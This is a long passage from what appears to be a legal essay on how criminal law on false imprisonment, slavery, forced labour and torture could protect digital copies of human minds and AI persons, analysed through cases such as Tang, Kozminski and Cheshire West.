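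A paused instance is closer to a sleeping prisoner. The same judgment says that a person serving a sentence remains deprived of liberty while asleep or unconscious, because they can't leave when they wake. It says courts should look realistically at the chance that the person will recover, and that medicating someone into unconsciousness to keep them compliant would be relevant, since the captor then doesn't have to restrain them. The employee is still detaining the workers if he pauses them each night so that they can't plan an escape. But Ana's host is not detaining her by pausing her for an hour to replace a faulty disk, if she will be free to go as usual afterwards.

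The file of a worker that the employee paused after one second might be almost indistinguishable from a snapshot that was never run. The law can still treat them differently, because criminal courts often decide cases on what happened rather than on what the evidence now looks like. Someone lived for that second only if the copy was run. The employee should not escape a charge of detention by pausing the workers when the police arrive.

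### Copies that do not know

The employee might run a worker in a perfect imitation of Ana's surroundings, so that it believes it is at home and never tries to leave. English law dealt with detention unknown to the victim in *Meering v Grahame-White Aviation Co* (1919). The company suspected Meering of stealing varnish and asked him to come to its office, where he agreed to wait, unaware that its security men had orders not to let him leave. The Court of Appeal upheld a verdict that the company had imprisoned him, and Lord Justice Atkin said that a person could be imprisoned while asleep, drunk or unconscious. The House of Lords approved his view in 1988, though it thought a victim who knew nothing and suffered no harm would normally receive only nominal damages.

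German courts reach much the same result because they read the offence as protecting a person's *potential* freedom to move, whether or not the person wants to move. American civil law is narrower. According to the American Law Institute's summary, a victim must either know of the confinement or be harmed by it. A criminal statute for digital minds should follow the English rule. Otherwise, the more thoroughly captors deceived their victims, the safer they would be from prosecution, and software is far easier to deceive thoroughly than human beings are. Bradley and Saad think that developers would have safety reasons to deceive Emma about her virtual confinement, so the captor need not be a sadist or a thief.

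### Contented copies

It is unclear whether a copy is unlawfully detained if it knows that it can't leave but says it is happy. British judges have changed their minds about the closest human parallel. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered three people with learning disabilities who lived in comfortable homes. Two of them, known as MIG and MEG, seemed happy there. The majority held that their contentment made no difference and that the state had deprived all three of their liberty, because they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave.

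In June 2026 seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled the Cheshire West decision. Courts must now weigh a person's whole situation, including the kind of place, the purpose of the restrictions and how the person feels about them. Somebody who lacks the legal capacity to decide where to live may still understand enough to show that they are happy, and that can amount to valid consent. On this approach, neither MIG nor MEG had lost her liberty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* notes that the change took effect immediately. In a statement quoted in New Law Journal, the charities Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society objected that removing the safeguards makes it easier for abuse "to go unnoticed behind closed doors".

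The ruling concerns Article 5, not the crime of false imprisonment, and in 2020 the same court refused to align the two. It is still the fullest recent judicial discussion of confining people who are content to be confined. At first sight it helps the employee, because if the workers tell investigators that they like it there, perhaps nobody is detaining them.

On a closer reading, it helps him very little. The restrictions on MIG and MEG were for their own care, in settings as close to normal life as possible, while the employee shut the workers in for his own profit. The UK Supreme Court also said that compliance may carry little weight, particularly if someone has given the person sedatives that suppress objections, and that courts should not infer consent where there is serious doubt. Someone who can edit a mind can suppress objections much more effectively than a sedative can. The revised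 code adds that people can't consent in advance to being deprived of their liberty later, when they may have lost capacity, which is another reason Ana's signature would not bind a worker.

A deeper objection is that the contentment might be genuine because somebody designed it. Bradley and Saad discuss two thought experiments of this kind. Steve Petersen imagined the Person-o-matic, a machine that makes artificial persons to order, and argued that it is permissible to make ones who want above all to serve us. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that joyfully dives into the sun to collect data because its makers built it to want that. Bradley and Saad are doubtful about both, because such a mind may lack self-respect and its makers may have denied it any chance to reflect on and change its values. They add that Emma's case is different, since she can't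 be made to endorse her servitude from the start and would need long training first.

Investigators can ask whether a woman with Ana's memories and opinions would probably enjoy 300 days of clerical work on a stranger's server, and if not, they can look for signs that her copy was edited. An AI built from scratch has no original to compare it with. Caviola and Saad suggest that some digital minds may not care about being switched off and may have no interest in political life, but also that companies may train them not to claim rights. An outsider who hears an AI say that it is happy to stay may be unable to tell which of these is the reason.

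A workable rule would give less weight to what the copy says and more to whether it could leave. If a copy has been told the truth about its situation, has a real offer of transfer and chooses to stay, nobody is detaining it, even if its preferences seem strange. If the operator would have stopped it from leaving, its expressions of contentment should not be a defence unless he can show that neither he nor anyone working with him produced them.

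### Child abduction and enforced disappearance

Child abduction is another crime against liberty with features worth borrowing. Section 2 of the UK's Child Abduction Act 1984 makes it an offence to take or detain a child under sixteen, without lawful authority or reasonable excuse, so as to remove or keep the child from anyone entitled to lawful control. The prosecutor need not prove a taking if the child was detained. The child's agreement is no defence, because the offence protects the parents' position as well as the child.

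This would recognise both Ana and the workers as victims, which no other offence against liberty does, but it would also give Ana control of the workers. A court that applied it would return a thousand captives to her, and she might put them to work herself. The workers also don't need a guardian as children do, because they have an adult's judgment from the moment they are created. The model suits only copies that can't look after themselves, such as the brain-damaged emulations that Sandberg feared. Their guardian should be whoever would care for them best, who may not be Ana.

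Enforced disappearance is a better match in some ways. The 2006 convention against it defines the crime as a deprivation of liberty by state agents, or by people acting with the state's support or acquiescence. This must be followed by a refusal to acknowledge the deprivation of liberty or by concealment of the victim's fate or whereabouts, which places the victim outside the protection of the law. The employee concealed the workers, and they had no protection, but he was not acting for a state. The convention requires states to investigate similar acts by private persons but does not classify them as enforced disappearance.

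If a security service did the copying, the definition would fit almost exactly. Its officers could secretly copy a dissident and interrogate the copy for months while the dissident went to work as usual, unaware. When someone disappears, relatives usually raise the alarm, and the convention also counts anyone who suffers harm as a direct result of the disappearance as a victim. Here the relatives would have no reason to raise the alarm, because the dissident would still be at home.

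The convention also covers people who were never free. Article 25 requires states to punish the wrongful removal of children born while their mothers were in secret captivity, as happened under Argentina's dictatorship. A legislature could apply two more of the convention's rules to private offenders. Concealing a running copy could increase the sentence for detaining it, and the time limit for prosecution could start only when the detention ends, as the convention provides for disappearances. Copies can run in secret for decades, so a limit that started on the first day would often expire before anyone discovered the detention.

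### Old offences or a new one

Legislators could protect copies by extending the existing offences or by writing new ones. Brenner, in *Is There Such a Thing as "Virtual Crime"?*, examined the same choice when computer crime was new. She divides a crime into conduct, mental state, surrounding circumstances and harm, and asks whether an offence committed by computer differs in any of these. Often it doesn't, and a new method alone is a poor reason for a new crime. Fraud committed by telephone was still fraud, and American law generally defines homicide by the death and not by the weapon.

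Under this test, detaining a copy needs no new crime, because the captor's conduct, his intention and the loss of liberty are the same as in ordinary false imprisonment, and only the method, using a server, is different. Legislators could amend the existing offence to cover protected digital minds and define what leaving means for them. Courts could then apply existing case law on consent, mistake and lawful excuse, which would take decades to develop for a new offence.

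Kidnapping is a poor fit for copying, which moves nobody and harms the source through a loss of control over her own mind. If legislators expanded the offence to cover copying, a researcher who ran a copy for a minute by mistake could face a charge with a possible life sentence, and the charge would confuse the public because nobody would be missing. Legislators have added offences before when existing ones did not cover a real harm. Brenner describes stalking as a relatively new crime, and a stalker may do nothing on any single day that was previously illegal.

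A separate offence might duplicate the law on computer misuse, and prosecutors might charge it instead of the more serious offence of detention because it is easier to prove. It could also discourage research if its terms were vague. But computer misuse law does not apply when the host itself copies Ana, and that case alone seems to justify the overlap.

The offence might have these elements:

1. *Conduct.* The accused makes or obtains a snapshot of a protected mind, or starts an instance from one.
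2. *Circumstances.* The source has not given specific consent to that act.
3. *Mental state.* The accused knows that the file represents a protected mind, and knows that the consent is missing or is reckless about it.
4. *Harm.* The prosecutor need not prove any further harm.

Starting an instance should carry a heavier penalty than storing a snapshot, since it brings someone into existence. A maximum sentence of three years for storage would match the maximum for secretly analysing someone's DNA. "Starting an instance" would mean starting a process that can diverge from the original. Some systems run the same computation on two machines in sync, so that one can take over if the other fails. As long as neither has experiences that the other lacks, the operator has not created a second person. The offence would not cover chatbots that merely imitate someone, and it would apply to AI systems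 only after the expert committee had decided what counts as one mind.

The law should provide a clear defence for backups, covering a stored copy that the host makes for the source's protection, keeps secure and starts only if the source has stopped for good. Suppose that a network fault convinces the host that Ana is lost, so it starts her backup, and an hour later it finds the original running normally in another building. The host made an honest mistake and has committed no crime, but there are now two people who think they are Ana, and deleting either would kill somebody. Bradley and Saad raise a related doubt, that backups reduce the danger of wrongful destruction by multiplying the chances of wrongful creation.

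**Emergency rescue** should be a defence for someone who copies a mind because it would otherwise perish. If the server room is on fire and a technician sends Ana's state to another city without asking her, he is like a doctor who operates on an unconscious patient. He should have to show that he reasonably believed the danger was real, that there was no time to obtain consent and that he copied no more than he needed to. He should then hand over control as soon as he can. A rescuer who still has the copy on his own computer a year later is detaining it, even if he keeps it there for its safety.

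**Containment** is the hardest defence to draft, and it applies more to a charge of detention than to one of copying. A developer may say that it must hold a mind like Emma because she would be dangerous if released, and sometimes this will be true. Bradley and Saad accept that there is strong moral reason to make such a mind safe if anyone creates it, but they are suspicious of developers who claim to be choosing the lesser evil. Harming outsiders for the good of one's own group has a bad history, and developers who act on the argument that a less scrupulous rival would do worse intensify the race they cite as justification.

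Human law already allows the detention of people who have committed no crime, including those with dangerous infections or some mental illnesses. But it requires a legal procedure and lets them challenge the decision in court. The same conditions would suit digital minds. In an emergency, a company could hold one for a few days, measured in both the mind's subjective time and calendar time. It would then have to satisfy an independent tribunal that the danger was real and that no milder measure would be enough. The mind should have a lawyer who does not work for the company.

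## Copies made for forced labour and other exploitation

False imprisonment covers the employee's holding the thousand workers captive, but not his taking 300 days of work from each. If each worked eight hours in every day it experienced, he obtained 2.4 million hours of labour in one month, which he could have sold for $48 million at $20 an hour. If the workers count as persons, his conduct looks like slavery or forced labour. But a criminal statute needs a narrow definition of exploitation, because a broad one would also cover badly paid jobs and ordinary uses of a computer.

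### The powers of an owner

The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". No country now lets one person own another, so the definition would be useless if it required legal title. In *Slavery Convention*, a historical note for the United Nations, Jean Allain explains that "status" is a legal position and "condition" a factual one. International courts now accept that someone can be a slave without a legal owner. In 2016 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights described the powers of ownership as control that significantly deprives a person of liberty, exercised with intent to exploit them.

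The fullest application to a modern business is the High Court of Australia's *The Queen v Tang* (2008). Wei Tang owned a licensed brothel in Melbourne. Five Thai women had come to Australia voluntarily to work as prostitutes, on terms that required each to work off a "debt" of about $45,000. A jury convicted Tang of possessing and using slaves, an appeal court quashed the convictions, and the High Court restored them. The High Court looked for particular powers of an owner, and the employee has nearly all of them.

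| Power | Tang's brothel | Ana's workers |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and selling | A syndicate including Tang bought four of the women for $20,000 each | The employee has sold nobody, but could sell any of them |
| Control of movement | Tang kept their passports, and they rarely went out without permission or supervision | They cannot leave his machine |
| Use of their labour | Six days a week, up to 900 customers each | 300 days each, on whatever he chooses |
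| Pay | No cash except on a weekly "free day" | None |
| Disposal | Two women paid off their debts and went free | He can delete them whenever he likes |

The employee need not sell anyone, because any one of these powers can be enough. His power of disposal extends to a copy's life, which is more than slave-owners formally had. The judgment quotes an old description of the owner's power over a slave's person, property and limbs, "life only excepted".

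The High Court also held that harsh and exploitative working conditions are not slavery in themselves, and neither is an employer's ordinary control over staff. The control must be of the kind and degree that ownership would bring. This suggests a usable definition for digital minds: *someone exploits a protected mind if he uses it for his own or another's benefit while controlling it as an owner controls a thing*. A copy that can transfer elsewhere and keeps its wages is an employee, even if it is bored and badly paid. The definition also excludes software such as a spreadsheet, which is not a protected mind.

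The accused must also know what he is controlling. In Tang's case, the trial judge told the jury that she had to know the facts that made the women slaves, though not the legal definition. The appeal court required proof that she regarded them as mere property. Here, that requirement would oddly be met by a man who sincerely believes his workers are just software, because he regards them as property. He should be guilty only if he knows, or recklessly ignores, the facts that make them protected minds.

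The definition could cover ordinary business practice if the expert committee ever lists a commercial AI system. Its developer sells access to it, keeps all the revenue, decides where it runs and retires it when a better model is ready. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a company's property claim is no better an argument against the personhood of AI agents than a slave-owner's claim was against the personhood of enslaved people. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* warns that treating future AI systems as objects could weaken the absolute prohibition of slavery, and cites the confusion in Roman law, which treated a slave as both a human being and a thing. Both points apply only if the system can be wronged. If it can, legal ownership is no defence, but a listing that took effect immediately could make staff across the industry criminally liable for slavery.

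The 1926 convention addressed a similar problem by requiring states to suppress the slave trade while letting them abolish slavery itself "progressively and as soon as possible". A legislature could likewise forbid new copying of a listed system at once and give companies a fixed period to provide a means of exit. The precedent is uncomfortable because the delay kept people enslaved for longer.

### What counts as forcing a copy to work

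The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids slavery and involuntary servitude, and it binds private individuals as well as governments. It does not state who is protected. In 2011 campaigners relied on this omission to sue SeaWorld on behalf of five orcas, but a federal court in California dismissed the case in 2012, ruling that the amendment applies only to persons. A digital copy's claim would probably fail for the same reason until the law recognised the copy as a person.

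The amendment allows forced labour as a punishment for crime, but only for a "party" who has been "duly convicted". Suppose Ana is in prison for fraud, and the prison makes a thousand copies of her and puts them to work. If the copies are separate people, the exception doesn't cover them, because none of them has been convicted. Rothblatt's view is that they are all Ana, which would mean that her conviction applies to every copy.

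American criminal law concentrates on how the offender makes someone work. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Kozminski* (1988). Two men with learning disabilities had worked on a Michigan dairy farm seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day and eventually for no pay. The farmers underfed them, told them not to leave and kept them away from their relatives. The government called the men "psychological hostages". The Court held that involuntary servitude requires physical restraint or injury, legal coercion, or the threat of one of these. It sent the case back for a new trial because the jury instructions had allowed a conviction for psychological pressure alone. The Court was concerned that a broader definition might cover a parent who gets an adult child to work in the family shop by threatening to withdraw affection.

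A sealed server isn't obviously a physical restraint on someone who has no body. But the Court read "physical" broadly when it discussed the padrones, men who brought Italian boys to American cities in the nineteenth century to beg and play music. The majority thought the boys were physically unable to leave because they were stranded without money or family. Justice Brennan objected that such coercion was plainly psychological, social and economic. His description is more accurate, but the majority's reading helps the workers, who are more thoroughly stranded than the boys were.

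Congress responded with a broader offence of forced labour, according to the US Department of Justice. Section 1589, in the US Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2024), makes it a crime to obtain someone's labour by using or threatening force, physical restraint, serious harm or abuse of law. It also covers a scheme to make the victim believe that refusing would lead to serious harm or restraint. Serious harm includes psychological, financial and reputational harm, if it would make a reasonable person with the same background and circumstances keep working. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if the victim dies.

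Section 1589 would cover the employee if he told the workers that anyone who refused would spend a subjective year alone in an empty room. It would also cover him if he threatened to do this to a different copy, because the section includes threats of harm to "another person". It probably would not cover him if he threatened nobody. For example, he might build an imitation of Ana's office in which each worker believes it is Ana, doing her usual job for her usual salary. Although the workers are locked in, they work because they are deceived, and section 1589 doesn't cover labour obtained by fraud unless the lie concerns serious harm or restraint.

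Under the ownership test, the deceived worker is still a slave, whatever it believes, because it can't leave, earns nothing and exists only as long as the employee allows. Human captors use coercion to get work out of people who know they are captives, but someone who controls everything a copy sees may never need to threaten it. A statute for digital minds should therefore define the main offence by the captor's powers over the copy and treat threats as an aggravating factor.

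### A source who signs for her copies

Suppose Ana wants the money. She signs a contract under which a thousand copies of her will work unpaid for 300 subjective days, and she will receive the proceeds.

A court would not need to decide whether Ana and the copies are the same person, because the contract would fail even if they were. The High Court of Australia held that a person who consented can still be a slave, since in some societies people could lawfully sell themselves. The Australian statute expressly covers slavery that results from a contract or debt "made by the person". American law reached a similar position through cases on peonage, or forced labour to pay off a debt. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit. Someone who breaks an employment contract may owe damages but cannot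 be forced to do the work.

Her signature can at most justify an offer to each copy. When a copy starts running, someone could explain the plan and ask whether it wants to take part. If it agrees, is free to leave at any time and has somewhere to go, it is a volunteer. Many copies of a generous person might agree, and a legislature has no good reason to stop them.

An operator is more likely to use debt than an outright contract of servitude. He might tell each copy that it owes him for the scan, the hardware and the electricity, and may leave once it has paid. Tang's syndicate did much the same. Each woman's debt was more than twice her purchase price, and she worked it off at $50 per customer. A 1956 supplement to the slavery convention defines debt bondage as a debtor's pledge of services whose reasonable value does not go towards the debt, or whose length and nature are not limited.

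Even a friendly proposal can come close to exploitation. Sudia imagined placing each artificial mind in a company with human shareholders, who might eventually free it out of respect or let it buy back its own shares. If the mind is a person, buying back its shares would mean buying its freedom from its owners. The law should say that nobody owes anything for the cost of being created, just as children don't owe anything for the cost of their birth.

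### Copies that want to serve

The employee could save himself trouble by editing Ana's snapshot so that every worker wakes up wanting to do his accounts.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of exploitation in relation to AI systems built from scratch. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that an AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human being should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers might impose. They worry especially about makers who give such an AI a desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for their benefit. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, compares a society with delighted AI servants to one with "a master race and a race of self-abnegating slaves". Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*,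 argues that the designer of such servants does wrong by violating their autonomy.

Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), defends designing robots that want to serve human ends. On this view, such a robot is not injured, because it gets what it wants and never had other wishes for its maker to override. Critics compare making such robots with engineering human beings to be eager servants, which almost everyone finds repellent. Petersen answers that few ethical theories can explain what would be wrong even with that, and that the explanations they do offer don't carry over to robots.

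That last point doesn't hold for an edited copy. Someone who drugs a woman so that she gladly hands over her savings satisfies the preference she has at that moment, but we still call it a crime because he replaced the preferences she had before. The employee likewise started with a mind that would have refused and removed the part that objected. He might say he drugged nobody, because he edited a file before anyone was running, but he knew the unedited copy would refuse and made the edit to prevent that. Brennan listed hypnosis among the ways to subjugate a worker's will, and an edit can be permanent. As on a charge of detention, the copy's contentment should be no defence if its captor produced it.

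Building an AI system to enjoy its work is much harder to criminalize. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that creating artificial servants with humanlike moral status may well be immoral but should not be a crime, except perhaps when they are extremely servile. That seems right, if only because a jury could not easily tell servility from helpfulness. Developers train today's assistants to be helpful, and few people would want them trained otherwise.

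A court could more easily examine what a company does when its servant changes its mind. In a case about women enslaved during the Bosnian war, a United Nations tribunal listed "psychological control" among the signs of enslavement. A company exercises that kind of control if it retrains a servant whenever the servant begins to want something else. *Against Coercion* would give AI agents a right against all non-consensual interference with how they work, but this is too broad because it would stop a developer from correcting a system that had become dangerous. The tribunal that reviews containment could also review retraining for safety, but retraining a servant because it wanted time off should count as evidence of slavery.

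### A worker that lasts an hour

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes "spurs", copies that each do a single task and then end or retire. He expects many of them to think of ending as more like forgetting an hour than dying. An employer could take a snapshot of a worker when she is rested and keen, and start a new copy of her from it every hour.

Forced labour can last as little as an hour, since section 1589 sets no minimum period and the older American servitude offence applies to holding someone "for any term". Whether such a short period could count as slavery is less certain, because duration is one of the factors on the tribunal's list. However, the power to dispose of a worker when its task is done is one of the clearest powers an owner can have. Whether deleting the copy is also a killing is a separate question.

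Some of these copies may be willing. If Ana shares Hanson's attitude, her copies will share it when they start. The employer should have to tell each copy how long it is due to run and, when the hour is up, offer it the chance to continue. If the offer is real and nearly all of them decline, the law should not override their choice. But an employer who honours the offer may gain a dependant every hour, and he can avoid that expense by never asking. A copy that had no choice about ending was exploited even if it would have chosen to end, just as an unpaid captive is a slave even if she likes the work.

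### Sex, experiments and secrets

**Sexual exploitation** is an obvious use for a mind that its captor can edit and reset. American sex trafficking law sets a minimum of 15 years in prison if the offender uses force, fraud or coercion, but it requires a commercial sex act, so it wouldn't cover a man who kept a copy for himself. In England, rape requires penetration of the victim's body. The offence of causing someone to engage in sexual activity without consent is more adaptable. In *R v Devonald* (2008), a man posing online as a young woman persuaded a 16-year-old boy to perform a sexual act in front of a webcam. The Court of Appeal upheld the man's conviction although he had never been in the same room as the boy. A legislature could extend that offence to acts that a copy experiences through a simulated body.

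It would also need a rule about age. A worker started last month with Ana's adult memories is an adult, but an emulated ten-year-old who has been paused for twenty years is still a child. The law should count the years a mind remembers or has experienced, but not the years it spent paused. It should not treat a child as an adult because someone has given the child false memories.

**Experiments** would be tempting for better reasons. A researcher could simulate a drug's effects in one of two otherwise identical copies of Ana, a comparison no human trial can achieve. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, requires the subject's voluntary consent and lets the subject end the experiment. Both rules suit copies, but a researcher must also not reset a copy that refuses and ask again, and ending the experiment must not end the copy. The first run of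 any new emulation is an experiment, so it would need a licence. Safety tests on a listed AI system would also be licensed rather than banned, because a ban would stop developers from finding out whether the system was dangerous.

**Extracting secrets** takes the least time and may do the source the most damage. A crude interrogator would threaten the copy, while a clever one would start it in an imitation of Ana's living room and ask it to log in to her bank. If it became suspicious, he would restart it from the same snapshot with a better story, as many times as he needed. The copy that finally gives him the password has suffered little and done almost no work, so a charge of forced labour would not cover the main wrong, which is that the copy was used against the person whose interests it would most want to protect. A statute should name this as a separate form of exploitation, with both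 Ana and the copy as victims.

Police and prosecutors might also exploit copies. The Fifth Amendment protects a suspect from having to testify against herself. But if the law treats each instance as a separate person, prosecutors could copy her, promise the copy immunity and compel it to testify about everything she did before the snapshot. This rule protects copies best, but it would take away their source's right to silence. Legislators can avoid this by making evidence obtained from a copy inadmissible against its source unless she agreed to that use.

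### Wages, rights and the criminal law

Hanson explains that employers would want copies because training a human expert takes decades and produces only one worker. A firm that can copy the best worker in a trade pays for the training once and has no reason to hire anyone less able. Competition among copies then drives wages down until they barely cover the cost of the hardware. Sudia, who feared the same fall in wages, calculated that a mind whose hosting cost $100 a month could live on $1,200 a year.

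If these forecasts are right, employers would eventually gain little from enslaving copies, since a free copy would cost hardly more than a captive one. They would be most tempted early on, while copies are rare and customers still pay what they would for human work. The employee's $48 million depends on those early conditions, so the law should be in place before a market for copies develops.

Other proposals would give digital minds rights instead of or alongside a criminal ban. In 2024 Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed economic rights for AI systems, which *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) compares to those of corporations. A mind that could make contracts and own property could charge for its work and save enough to move. A right to refuse work would go further and has a small precedent in company policy. In 2025 Anthropic allowed some of its Claude models to end persistently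 abusive conversations, partly in case the models' welfare matters.

These rights would help a digital mind with access to a lawyer considerably, but copying undermines them in ways that human workers never face. If a worker refuses a task on its fortieth day, the employer can reset it to the thirty-ninth and phrase the request differently. If a hundred copies strike, the employer can replace them with a hundred copies of a worker that didn't. A copy with no savings, competing against thousands of others with the same skills, may also accept almost any terms. A right to refuse would need a rule against resetting or replacing a worker for using it.

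A criminal ban gives copies a minimum of protection that they cannot waive, and a prosecutor can enforce it for victims who are hidden or don't know they are captives. It need not outlaw low wages, which are better left to employment law. It can also reach people who profit from forced labour without running the copies themselves. Under section 1589, anyone who knowingly benefits from a forced-labour venture faces the same penalty as the person who runs it if they knew of the forced labour or recklessly disregarded it. A firm that buys 2.4 million hours of bookkeeping from one man with a rented server should therefore ask him who is doing the work.

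## Copies made for torture

Besides the thousand workers, the employee ran one more copy of Ana at ordinary speed. He tortured it for a day and then reset it, and did this thirty times. Even if that copy counts as a person, most of the leading laws against torture would not cover him, because their drafters had police stations and prisons in mind and he acted as a private individual.

### Torture by officials

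The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture in Article 1 as intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering, "whether physical or mental", on a person for a purpose such as obtaining information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing someone, or for a discriminatory reason. The definition applies only if a public official or someone acting in an official capacity inflicts the pain, instigates it, or consents or acquiesces to it. It excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions.

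Parts of this definition suit a copy well. The suffering can be entirely mental, and the torturer's purpose can be to get information from the victim or "a third person", or to punish the victim for something a third person did. A security service that tortured a copy to make it, or Ana, reveal her secrets would therefore have a listed purpose whether or not the copy is Ana. The employee would also have one if he wanted Ana's passwords, but not if he tortured the copy only for enjoyment. The words "such purposes as" leave the list open, though a court might add only purposes of a similar kind.

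The convention doesn't cover him in either case, because it requires official involvement. Article 1 allows countries to pass wider laws, but the United States and the UK both kept this requirement when they implemented the convention.

The American offence is in the U.S. Code's *Torture* chapter, sections 2340 to 2340B. The offender must act "under the color of law", meaning with real or apparent official authority, and must specifically intend to inflict severe pain or suffering on someone in his custody or physical control, but needs no further purpose. The offence applies only outside the United States, and it is unclear where an American official has committed torture if he types the commands in Virginia and the copy runs on a server in Ireland.

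Section 134 of the UK's *Criminal Justice Act 1988* applies anywhere in the world, requires no purpose beyond causing the suffering, and covers suffering caused by an omission. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The section also allows a defence of "lawful authority, justification or excuse". According to Human Rights Tracker's *CAT concluding observations 2019, paragraph 13* (2019), the UN Committee against Torture has repeatedly asked the UK to repeal this defence because the UN convention permits no justification for torture. A statute on digital minds should omit the defence, because a government could otherwise authorise itself to torture copies during interrogation.

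In *R v Reeves Taylor* (2019), the UK Supreme Court considered how broadly to interpret "official" in section 134. Prosecutors had charged a woman with committing torture in Liberia in 1990, when a rebel army was trying to overthrow the government. The Court of Appeal had held that the section covers anyone who acts for a body that exercises the functions of government over civilians in territory it controls. The Supreme Court agreed that the body need not be a state, and distinguished official conduct from "purely private conduct". A bold prosecutor might argue that a company hosting thousands of digital minds governs them, since it makes their rules, polices them and controls who comes and goes, but the company operates under the law of a functioning state, whereas the rebels were trying to replace one. The argument also wouldn't cover the employee, because he was not acting for the company.

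According to the same judgment, torture can be a war crime or a crime against humanity without the involvement of a public official. But a war crime requires an armed conflict, and a crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so one man tormenting one copy would not qualify as either.

### Torture by private individuals

Some jurisdictions have a torture offence that anyone can commit. Under section 206 of FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, a person commits torture by inflicting great bodily injury with intent to cause "cruel or extreme pain and suffering" for revenge, extortion, persuasion or any sadistic purpose. The penalty is life imprisonment, according to the 2005 edition of the code on Justia.

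The employee probably has the necessary state of mind. Under California's model jury instructions, the Judicial Council's *CALCRIM No. 810. Torture (Pen. Code, § 206)* (2025), someone has a sadistic purpose if he intends to inflict pain for his own pleasure. The same instructions define great bodily injury as "significant or substantial physical injury" and cite a case in which smashed teeth, a split lip and a cut face were enough. A copy has no physical body, but the prosecutor could argue that its simulated body is the only body it has, and that a burn on a simulated hand injures it. However, the employee could cause the same agony by stimulating the modelled neurons directly, without altering the simulated body.

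California also does not require proof that the victim felt pain. This is sensible for a human victim, since the jury can see the injury and the torturer shouldn't benefit if the victim passed out. But the requirements are backwards for a digital victim, because the offence requires an injury that a copy may be unable to have and does not require the pain that is the whole reason for protecting one.

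Michigan's torture offence doesn't require bodily injury. *The Michigan Penal Code* (Michigan Legislature, 1931) also covers anyone who inflicts "severe mental pain or suffering" on a person in his custody or physical control, with intent to cause cruel or extreme pain. In a case before the Michigan Court of Appeals (2015), there was no evidence of great bodily injury, so the torture charge rested on the victim's mental suffering alone. However, custody requires *forcible* restriction or confinement, which may be hard to prove for a copy that wakes up already sealed in, as it is in kidnapping law. The mental injury must also change how the victim's mind functions in a "visibly demonstrable manner", according to WomensLaw's *750.85. Torture*. A prosecutor might meet that requirement with a record of the copy's activity, but it would be a novel argument.

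The best existing model is section 320A of Queensland's *Criminal Code 1899* (AustLII). It defines torture as "the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering on a person" by one or more acts. The pain or suffering may be physical, mental, psychological or emotional, "whether temporary or permanent". The offence does not require an official's involvement, custody, injury or a special purpose, and the maximum sentence is 14 years. In *R v Burns* (2000) (Queensland Judgments), a private offender had received four and a half years for it. If the state's parliament added protected digital minds to the section's meaning of "person", the section would cover the employee's case without further amendment.

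The Queensland offence is narrow because it requires a specific intention. Under the model jury direction, Queensland Courts' *Torture* (2017), the prosecution must prove that the accused acted *in order to* cause severe suffering, not just that he acted deliberately and the victim suffered. A company that neglected its copies until they were miserable would not be guilty of torture, though an offence modelled on animal cruelty could cover the neglect.

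| Offence | Who can commit it | What the prosecutor must prove about the suffering | Does it cover the employee, if the copy is a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN convention, Article 1 | Officials, or others with official involvement | Severe physical or mental pain or suffering | No |
| US federal law | People acting under colour of law, outside the US | Intent to inflict severe pain or suffering; if mental, it must involve prolonged harm | No |
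| UK, section 134 | Officials, or others with official involvement | Severe physical or mental pain or suffering | No |
| California | Anyone | Great bodily injury; no proof of pain | Probably not |
| Michigan | Anyone with custody or physical control | Great bodily injury or severe mental pain or suffering | Uncertain |
| Queensland | Anyone | Severe pain or suffering, even if temporary | Yes |

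### Suffering without physical contact

International law has long accepted that torture does not require physical contact. In 2020 Nils Melzer, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture, reported on methods that work without severe physical pain. He found that many states had invested in techniques that leave no readily identifiable physical trace, according to JURIST's *UN rights expert defines 'psychological torture' in new report* (2020). He applied the usual elements of torture (severe suffering, intention and purpose) to these techniques.

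In his report, published by the United Nations, he warns against confusing psychological *methods* with psychological *effects*. Beating a prisoner also causes trauma and depression, and terrifying him also affects his body. With a copy, physical and psychological methods are hard to distinguish at all. The employee changes numbers in a computer both to burn the copy's simulated hand and to convince it that its children are dead. These acts differ only in what the copy feels, so a statute should focus on that.

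Pau Pérez-Sales, editor of the journal *Torture*, goes further in his 2026 editorial *Coercion without contact*. He argues that surveillance, isolation, humiliation and manipulated perception can together cause severe suffering even if none would do so alone, and that courts should judge their cumulative effect. He lists the human needs that an abuser can attack, including bodily integrity, safety, agency, identity, close relationships and a place in a community. The employee controls everything the copy perceives, so he can attack all of these in an afternoon. Pérez-Sales also warns that interrogators could use physiological monitoring to tell when a prisoner is most vulnerable. With access to the copy's internal state, the employee could do this far more precisely. The editorial is a conceptual argument and reports no new clinical data, but its cumulative test suits a victim whose abuser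 can use their whole environment to hurt them.

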